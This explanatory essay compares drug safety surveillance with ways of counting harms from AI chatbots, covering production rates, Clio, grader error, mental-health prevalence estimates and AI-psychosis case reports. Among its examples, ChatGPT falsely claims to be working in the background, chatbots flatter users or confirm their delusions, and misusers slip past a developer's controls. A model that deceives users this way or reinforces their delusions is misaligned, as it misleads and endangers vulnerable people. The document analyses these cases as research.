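The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If the painkiller also causes a harmless rash and doctors send in 1,800 reports of it, the drug now has 2,000 reports, the liver cases fall to 1% of them, and the ratio drops from 10 to 1. The signal disappears even though the risk to the liver hasn't changed. A newspaper story about liver injury could raise the ratio. So could prescribing the drug mainly to heavy drinkers, because doctors would report liver injuries even if the drug didn't cause them. Analysts therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to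 read the case files, not as a way to rank drugs by danger.

Researchers could calculate the same ratio from an AI incident database, for example to check whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the incidents involving one chatbot. But the ratio would reflect what interests journalists as well as how the chatbot behaves.

### A denominator from insurance records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a surveillance system that would not depend on people choosing to send in reports. The system, Sentinel, uses records that insurers, pharmacies and hospitals routinely create. In *Advances in Drug Safety Surveillance Infrastructure in the US FDA Sentinel* (2025), Rishi Desai, an epidemiologist at Harvard Medical School, reports that it covers 22.3 billion pharmacy dispensings and 128.7 million people whose records are still growing. It also lists 500.1 million patient identifiers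 since 2000, far more than the population of the United States, partly because a person who changes insurer may appear twice.

According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each participating organisation keeps its own records rather than handing them to the FDA. It runs the FDA's analysis on them and sends back results that don't identify patients.

For the painkiller, analysts could find everyone who filled a first prescription, follow their records for six months and count the diagnoses of liver injury. They would then do the same for people who started a different painkiller. If they found 60 injuries per 100,000 new users of the first drug and 20 per 100,000 for the second, the difference would be 4 injuries per 10,000 patients. The comparison group matters as much as the denominator, because some people develop liver disease whatever they take.

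The two groups may still differ in ways that affect the result. Desai describes a comparison of opioids with anti-inflammatory painkillers in 21,343 patients, 899 of whom had acute kidney injury. The researchers had chosen 91 characteristics in advance that might affect a patient's risk. They also had another 14,846 features from claims and health records that could stand in for differences nobody had recorded directly.

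Insurance claims are bills, so it is hard to tell from them who counts as a case. A code for liver injury may mean only that a doctor ordered a test to rule it out. Sentinel's researchers therefore write algorithms that sort patients into cases and non-cases, then check what share of real cases the algorithm finds and what share of the patients it picks have the condition. They have also linked claims to health records, which include laboratory results and doctors' notes. The commercial part of this linked network covers 21 million people, according to *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024).

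Often the records are still not enough to answer the question, and the FDA then requires a separate study. In *Enhancing Postmarketing Surveillance of Medical Products With Large Language Models* (2024), Matheny, Yang and colleagues note that reviewers frequently judge observational data insufficient to assess a safety concern reliably.

### What a developer can count

An AI developer can estimate how often a defined behaviour, such as inventing a source, occurs in real use. It draws a random sample of the conversations on its servers, has a grader check each one for the behaviour, and divides the number of cases found by the size of the sample. The result is called the production rate. OpenAI has estimated production rates for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in five of its models, using samples of roughly 200,000 conversations or more for each. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by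 Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI compares these rates with forecasts it makes by replaying old conversations with a new model.

No drug regulator can pick patients at random, on any day, and see how each of them is doing. AI developers can do the equivalent with their users, but only by processing what people have told a chatbot in confidence.

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in *Clio* (2024). If a woman asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould in her flat in Leeds, Clio has a model summarise the request without private details, as something like "write a complaint to a landlord". Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model reads a sample from each group, or cluster, and writes a title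 and a short description. Clio arranges thousands of these clusters under broader headings, and an analyst can browse them without opening any conversations.

Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. If only the woman and two neighbours had written about their landlord, the analyst would not see the cluster. Another model then removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

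Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit based on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They offer no formal privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind, so one clean audit isn't enough to establish that Clio protects privacy.

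The privacy protections also make Clio worse at finding rare harms. A single case of extreme misuse will not form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one such investigation, Clio grouped together many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so a case report on any one account would have shown nothing wrong.

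### Distress and disempowerment in numbers

The best-known estimates from AI models in use concern users' mental health and come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
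|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, because even someone in a crisis sends many ordinary messages. For suicide, the definitions also differ, since the figure for users covers only explicit signs while the figure for messages includes implicit ones. Someone planning a crisis service would want the number of people, while an engineer checking the model's replies would probably want the number of messages.

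These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. As OpenAI points out, mental illness exists in every society, and some people presumably talk to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A Sentinel analyst would compare these users with a similar group who used something else, but OpenAI published no such comparison. Even a developer with an excellent denominator may therefore not know whether the rate would have been lower without its product.

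The estimates are more useful for tracking the model's own behaviour. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those that suggested emotional reliance. But clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, and OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions and tools will change.

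Two later OpenAI publications give no new prevalence figures with which to update the table. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, puts weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October percentages still held, 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, raises a problem for any count of this sort. Sometimes the danger is apparent only when someone reads two separate conversations together, so a grader that reads one at a time will miss it.

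In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). As the headline suggests, a safeguard can miss the cases it is meant to catch. Two months earlier, Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* listed how well the guardrails work in practice as an open question. A count of alerts can't show how well they work, because it leaves out the cases they missed.

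Anthropic's largest published estimate of this type concerns a vaguer harm, "disempowerment". *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. The study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations where disempowerment was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

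The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief that the government is plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Users were severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis, more often, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. In most cases, they could not see whether the user was actually harmed.

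An average over all conversations hides differences in risk between types of use. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If many more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even though conversations about relationships were no safer. Drug researchers avoid this problem by calculating the rate of a pregnancy complication among pregnant patients only. Developers should likewise publish rates by type of use.

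Sharma and colleagues also report that moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This finding is weaker than the others because it rests on conversations that users chose to submit as feedback. They acknowledge that the people who send feedback may have changed over the year. Anthropic had a denominator for the week in December, but for the trend it was in much the same position as a regulator relying on spontaneous reports.

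### When almost every flag is false

All these rates depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes. For rare behaviour, even a very good grader can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other conversations. In 10 million conversations, the grader would catch 90 of the 100 real cases, but it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its roughly 10,090 flags would be correct.

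If the behaviour were more common, occurring in 1 of every 100 conversations, about 90% of the same grader's flags would be right. So a developer shouldn't describe a grader only as "99.9% accurate". OpenAI makes this point about its mental health estimates, comparing them to a screening test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

False alarms also distort the measured rate. In the example, the true rate is 1 per 100,000, but the grader flags about 101 per 100,000. If the behaviour became twice as common, the flagged rate would rise only to about 102, a change too small to notice.

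In principle, a developer can subtract the false alarms if it knows the grader's error rate very precisely. An error rate of 0.101% instead of 0.1% would add one false flag per 100,000 conversations, as many as there are real cases. Checking the flagged conversations again is more practical. If a second, more careful grader keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to read. OpenAI's LASER method similarly combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which conversations are worth evaluating.

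The calculation for the second grader is optimistic because it treats the two graders' mistakes as unrelated, and graders tend to make mistakes on the same kinds of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings and found that the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, probably because a CV contains many personal details. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and two graders might both mistake a fantasy battle for a real threat. Misses were clustered too, as the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

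Someone has to read the doubtful cases. OpenAI's team for this is tiny and cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

Grading errors could also have inflated Sharma and colleagues' estimate that 0.076% of conversations involved severe reality distortion. If their grader had wrongly rated 0.1% of conversations severe, it would have produced more severe ratings than they found in total. Its rate of such errors must therefore be lower, but how much lower is hard to say. They report that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a grader that rated a moderate case severe would still pass this test. Suppose that 2% of all conversations were moderate and the grader rated 1 in 50 of them severe. Those mistakes would make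 up 0.04% of conversations, more than half of the published figure. The screening step biases the estimate downward, because it missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. The estimate is probably good enough to show that severe cases are neither common nor extremely rare, but not to detect a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point from one model to the next.

### Conversations missing from the count

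A production rate describes only the conversations the developer examined. The published results from Clio exclude business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Anthropic includes some API traffic in its safety investigations, but not traffic from certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep the text. OpenAI's search for unknown faults, described below, uses only conversations from people whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

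For zero-retention customers, the developer is in the opposite position to a drug regulator. It bills these customers, so it has a good idea of how much they use the model, but it has no stored conversations in which to count harms.

Missing conversations can bias a measured rate if they differ from the rest, and there are reasons to think they do. An AI agent that edits a company's software is much more likely to delete files than a chatbot asked for a recipe, so the rate of file deletion in consumer chats would be a poor guide to the rate in business use. People who opt out may also discuss more sensitive things. Suppose a fifth of users opt out, and a harm occurs in 30 of every 100,000 of their conversations but in only 10 of every 100,000 among other users. If both groups talk to the model equally often, the developer will report a rate of 10 per 100,000 when the true rate is 14.

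Sentinel has gaps of this kind as well. Insurance claims don't include uninsured people or aspirin bought with cash. But several insurers and hospital systems contribute to Sentinel, and an FDA analyst can ask all of them the same question. Nobody can yet ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same question and add up the answers. Their rates aren't comparable either, because each company writes its own definitions and uses its own graders.

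### Finding harms nobody has defined

A grader needs a description of what to look for. McBride had none when he noticed the malformations and worked back to thalidomide.

Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI describes a comparable way of working back from outcomes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026). The premise is that people's mood often worsens when a model fails them, even if they don't complain or don't realise what went wrong. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged. The judges then assess whether anything ChatGPT did might have caused this, quote their evidence and rate the severity. Finally, models group the diagnoses to show which faults recur.

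Some of the faults would be hard to anticipate. ChatGPT told one user that it was working on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do this, and the user waited for hours. When another user felt a strong earthquake, ChatGPT repeatedly insisted, based on outdated sources, that there was no evidence of one nearby. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and got one that deleted whole rows of data. This mistake would be hard to spot from the code alone, but it became obvious when the user came back, surprised and annoyed, to say that the data was gone.

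Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to include a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That figure is much like a proportional reporting ratio of 2. It compares how often a problem occurs in two sets of conversations. It can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what caused the bad mood, because people also get upset when their code won't run or when they are talking about a divorce.

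A search can double the odds of finding a fault and still miss most faults. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the others. Searching only the conversations where the mood worsens would then cover about a tenth of all violations. This would be a very poor way to count faults, but it may be quite a good way to discover new kinds, because investigators need only a few clear examples of each.

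Some evidence suggests that the judges detect real differences. Without being told what to expect, they found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than the older GPT-4o but had a less colloquial tone, which matched what users were saying on social media. More capable judges also did better on a test set labeled by human experts, where GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models and rated their severity more accurately. But finding differences that people already knew about is easier than finding new ones, and Sheahan doesn't report how many of the new diagnoses held up when a person investigated them.

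Drug researchers hope to use language models in a similar way. Matheny and colleagues suggest that such models could find new harms in the free text of health records, where a doctor may have described a symptom that fits no standard code. They worry about the same weakness, that language models sometimes make things up, because each false signal could cost the FDA and others a good deal of money to investigate. Drug researchers have an advantage because a patient's record may run for years after the prescription. Sheahan's judges have only the conversation, so they will miss a user who follows bad advice, is harmed by it a month later and never tells ChatGPT.

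They will also miss harms that people enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In some of the severe cases, Claude assured people that they were prophets or had a divine mission, which may well have improved their mood.

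## From a logged conversation to harm in the world

If a chatbot tells a user that he is a prophet, he may laugh and close the window or he may leave his job and family, and the log of the conversation can be identical in both cases. For him to come to harm, the model has to behave badly, somebody has to act on what it wrote, and the action has to hurt someone. A complete log contains the model's behaviour, but it contains the action only when the user mentions it or the model carries it out itself, and it seldom contains the harm.

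### The production rate as a surrogate

Suppose a model wrongly advises people to stop taking a heart medicine in 1,000 conversations a month. One user in ten follows the advice, and 5 of those 100 people end up in hospital. The developer then releases a better model, which gives the bad advice in only 500 conversations a month. But people trust the new model more because they find it more reliable in general, and three in ten now follow the advice. At the same risk, seven or eight of those 150 people go to hospital, so injuries rise by half even though the production rate has halved.

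A production rate is therefore a surrogate endpoint. Doctors accept blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes because trials measured both and found that drugs that lowered blood pressure generally also reduced strokes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published production rates without a corresponding measurement of injuries. A pre-release evaluation is one step further from the injury, because it predicts only the production rate.

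This argument has exceptions, because sometimes the output is the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude pictures. Jiao and colleagues treat the depiction itself as the harm. If the app's operator counted such pictures, it would be counting harms, although it still wouldn't know how many classmates had seen each one.

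The gap also narrows when the model acts on its own as an agent. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's September report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic's investigators could see the theft in the log but were less sure of the consequences. At an energy company, the intruders claimed they could remotely control the charging current of customers' home car chargers, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

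A complete log can also fail to reveal harm. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. A grader that checked conversations one by one would probably have passed nearly all of them.

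A production rate measures harm directly when the output itself does the damage, and fairly closely when an agent's actions do. With advice, persuasion and companionship, harm depends on what a person does next, so the rate is only a surrogate for it.

### How drug investigators judge cause

Someone who comes to harm after using a product might have come to harm anyway, so drug investigators look for evidence that the product caused the harm. They start with timing. A rash that appears two days after the first tablet is more suspicious than one that appears two years later. They check whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient took it again. They also look for other explanations, such as the illness being treated or another medicine.

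The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses these checks to grade cases as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", among other grades. A "certain" case needs plausible timing, a plausible response to stopping the drug and no competing explanation. According to the centre, few cases fall at either end of the scale, partly because doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again. It also says that no such grading system has produced a precise and reliable estimate of how likely the drug is to have caused the harm.

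One case is seldom enough to establish a signal. According to WHO-UMC's *Clinical assessment*, the centre assesses a series of similar cases using the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. These include the strength of the association, its consistency across settings, and whether harm increases with dose.

All this works best for unusual events. For common ones, investigators have to compare the number of cases among people who took the drug with the number they would expect without it, called the background rate.

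### Rofecoxib and the problem of common events

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks, and spontaneous reports were a poor way to discover this. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial *COX-2 Inhibitors*, Drazen (2005) explains that reporting schemes can detect an increase in a rare event such as sudden liver failure, but that increases in heart attacks or strokes are much harder to detect. He adds that these common events matter more for public health.

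AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises trials whose control groups had a median rate of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients per year. At that rate, a doctor with 50 such patients would see one heart attack among them about every fourteen years. If a drug doubled the risk, she would see one about every seven years and would have no reason to suspect the drug. Yet among a million patients, that doubling would mean about 1,450 additional heart attacks a year. The patients' illness could also seem to explain the heart attacks, because rheumatoid arthritis often comes with heart disease, as Berman (2021) points out.

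The first strong evidence came from a large trial in 2000, which found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so rofecoxib might have been harmful, naproxen might have protected the heart, or the difference might have been chance. The prevailing explanation was that naproxen was protective, according to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004).

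Drazen complains that nobody then ran a trial designed to settle the question. Instead, the manufacturers of rofecoxib and similar drugs monitored patients' hearts while testing the drugs for other uses. One of those trials, on preventing growths in the bowel, showed the danger clearly enough for Merck to withdraw rofecoxib in September 2004. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) looked for the effect in existing records from the Californian health plan Kaiser Permanente, comparing rofecoxib with celecoxib, its most common alternative.

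Many of the harms that people fear from chatbots, such as depression, insomnia, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, are common among people who have never used one. In that respect they resemble heart attacks more than liver failure, which is rare. If a chatbot made any of them moderately more frequent, doctors would see slightly more cases of a problem they already see every week. They will write up the strange cases instead, such as a patient whose delusion is about the chatbot itself, and those may account for only a small part of the harm.

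### A suspicion that better data did not confirm

Better data can also clear a product. GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy treat diabetes and obesity. The American labels of three of them, all for weight loss, warned of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, largely because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. The FDA opened an investigation in July 2023 after receiving reports about the GLP-1 drugs themselves.

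By January 2024 the FDA had found no link between GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but the data were too limited to rule out a small risk (Deccan Herald, *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs*, 2026). Because each trial had recorded too few cases, the FDA combined 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used Sentinel, its network of insurance and health records, to compare about 1.16 million diabetes patients who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started a different type of diabetes drug. Intentional self-harm was no more common in the GLP-1 group. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

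The two analyses make up for each other's weaknesses. The trials assigned treatment at random, so the groups were alike at the start, but people in trials differ from ordinary patients. The Sentinel study covered a huge number of ordinary patients, but only those with diabetes. It also relied on insurance claims, which can show self-harm that led to treatment but not private thoughts. Together, the analyses are convincing evidence against a large effect.

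An investigator who suspected that a chatbot was causing suicidal thoughts would have the equivalent of the reports from 2023. She might also have the exact words of the conversations, a kind of evidence the FDA lacked. But she would have no equivalent of the 91 trials, and no system that could track hospital admissions among two million users and a comparison group.

### When nobody can tell whether it was misuse

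For some conversations, even the first step is uncertain, because nobody can tell whether the user was doing anything wrong. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of scientists who used Claude for research on viruses or toxins. All had evaded the company's controls, for example by hiding which country they were in. But the same research can lead to a vaccine or medicine as well as a weapon. Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm".

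In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz something similar about a project planned for a military institute: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, because the consequences of missing a real weapons programme could be severe. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whom to serve, but the bans made under it don't provide a meaningful count of misuse.

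None of the five cases counts as misuse if the term requires proven intent to do harm, but all five count if it includes any work that could help a weapons programme. The total also depends on how widely Anthropic searches. In a wider search, it examined 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. A rise from five cases to ten next year could mean more weapons work, more vaccine work or a more thorough search.

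Better graders wouldn't solve this. A developer can correct for a grader's false alarms only if somebody can eventually determine which flags were right. Here that depends on an intention that may not appear in the text and that even the user may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

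Readers tend to drop the uncertainty when they describe these cases. Volz's article opens with "several potential plots", and Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right, but Anthropic did not go that far. Developers could grade each published case by how certain it is, as drug investigators do, to keep readers from retelling a "possible" case as a confirmed one.

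### Delusions and suicides

In mental health cases, the harm is often clear but its cause is disputed. Several lawsuits allege that long conversations with chatbots deepened people's delusions, drew them away from daily life or contributed to suicide, according to a summary of press coverage by Awesome Capital (2025). Unlike most other sources, a lawsuit can combine a long record of a person's conversations with a known outcome for that person. But because families sue after something terrible has happened, their cases can't show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. An allegation also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

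In one widely reported case, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship over several months with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities, and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues, who include the death in their collection, observe that such a relationship can end in harm without any single exchange crossing a safety threshold.

Psychiatrists' case reports also include the patient's medical history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She had slept very little, took a prescribed stimulant and had spent a night questioning ChatGPT about him. ChatGPT told her that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible, but also that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Her delusions resolved in hospital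 with antipsychotic medicine. After she went home, she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and three months later the delusions returned.

The case resembles a drug reaction that stopped on withdrawal and came back on re-exposure, but other things changed at the same times. In hospital she also stopped the stimulant and started the antipsychotic. Before the relapse her psychiatrist had reversed both changes, and she had again lost sleep, this time because of air travel. ChatGPT had moved to a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. A drug investigator would probably grade the case "possible". Pierre and colleagues draw one firmer conclusion from her chat logs, that the chatbot helped to form the first delusions and was not merely their subject. Drug investigators have no equivalent of these logs,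 though a blood test can show that a patient took a drug.

In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard (2026) reports a case with fewer competing explanations. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He was convinced that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard sees the case as support for the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

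The timing fits but could be a coincidence, because mania often begins in early adulthood and many young adults use ChatGPT. If 10 in every 100,000 people had a first episode each year, about 1,000 of 10 million heavy users would fall ill annually even if chatbots were harmless, and some would have been absorbed in conversation with one at the time. Heavy use may also be an early symptom. Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the American case report, told UCSF (2026) that one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. He thinks heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness that was already developing.

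Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, shows how the factors can combine. The doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause, but they thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and cooperation with treatment. A recent review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

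### What health records have shown

Østergaard's group also searched the records of 53,974 patients in the psychiatric services of one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings. Among more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of these terms. Two researchers read all 181 and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

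The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but that is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search could find only cases where the patient or doctor happened to raise the subject. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD's incident database entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), nevertheless states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

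In October 2026, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a larger study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 (0.013%) of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked with chatbot use. The Danish figure for delusions alone works out to 0.02%. The two rates are close, considering how differently the researchers defined their cases, but both depend on what doctors chose to record.

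Bergson's group also separated out patients whom a careless reviewer would have counted. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 28 people who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, and 17 whose interactions with a chatbot were neutral. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radios and televisions, so some will now have them about AI.

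About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. In 64% of the AI psychosis cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. They rarely judged that it had set off new ones. This best fits the worsening of an existing illness, one of Sarma's three possibilities. But the raters worked from doctors' notes and used a scale that nobody has clinically validated.

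Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because more than half of the study period falls after the release, and about 16 cases would be expected there if they were spread evenly. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew over those years.

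Some psychiatrists doubt that there is much to find. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never came. His experience fits the low numbers from Denmark and Tennessee and is good evidence against an epidemic of psychosis. It is weaker evidence against a moderate increase, which a single clinic could easily miss, as doctors did with rofecoxib. Neither health-record study compared chatbot users with similar non-users, so neither can show whether the risk rose.

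### Third parties and slow harm

Health records cover people who used the chatbot, but Jiao and colleagues found that AI frequently harms children who have never used the system involved. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system that scans for weapons mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The system's log would show a detection but no sign that anything had gone wrong. The mistake was ordinary but became serious because nobody checked before the police responded. Having someone at the school look at the picture first might reduce harm more than halving the number of such errors.

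Most of these incidents come from the OECD's news monitor, so they can't be used to estimate how common such harms are. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about what went wrong as provisional, because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the causes. That disagreement doesn't change the fact that third parties were harmed. The girls in Almendralejo had no conversation for anyone to monitor, and they could not have protected themselves by changing their settings.

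Slow harm is hard to link to a chatbot for a different reason. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes people who use a chatbot compulsively, sleep badly and withdraw from other people, even though nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe. Such a person may never see a doctor. If they do, neither patient nor doctor may be able to say when the problem began, and without a starting date they can't apply the usual test of whether the problem began after the chatbot use.

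Developers can see who talks to the chatbot for five hours a day or at four in the morning, but this measures exposure rather than harm. Someone using it at four in the morning may be losing sleep because of it, may already have insomnia, or may be a night nurse on her break. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about their sleep, friendships and mood several times over a year or more, preferably starting before they became heavy users.

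### Linking conversations to outcomes

The obvious remedy is to link developers' usage records with hospitals' health records. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to do this on a small scale by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. Such a study could show what a dangerous conversation looks like, but because it starts with people who are already ill, it can't measure how much chatbots raise the risk for everyone else.

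That would take far more people. If 30 in every 100,000 light users went into hospital with a first psychosis each year, and heavy use raised the number to 36, researchers would have to follow about 1.4 million heavy users and as many light users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. The FDA's Sentinel study of GLP-1 drugs had a little over a million patients in each group, so the scale is realistic for a health regulator, though not for a university that recruits volunteers.

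Researchers could link AI use to hospital records without seeing any conversations. A developer could supply a few facts about each account, such as hours of use per week, the model version and whether a grader had flagged signs of distress. An independent body could match accounts to hospital records, replace the names with codes and give researchers only the coded data. Researchers could then test whether admissions fall when a model is withdrawn. Because a developer can replace a model for millions of people on the same day, no drug study could easily match the scale of this test. If GPT-4o's flattery had been making people ill, admissions should have fallen more among its heaviest users than among light users after OpenAI replaced it. If a developer gave a new model to a random half of its users first, comparing the two halves would be close to a clinical trial.

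The risk to privacy would still be high. A coded list showing who had a flagged conversation about suicide and who later entered a psychiatric ward would be extremely sensitive. Someone who knew a person's admission date and roughly when they used the chatbot might be able to identify their record. A court or an insurer might demand access. People who learned of the scheme might stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that keeps no records, which would also make the data worse.

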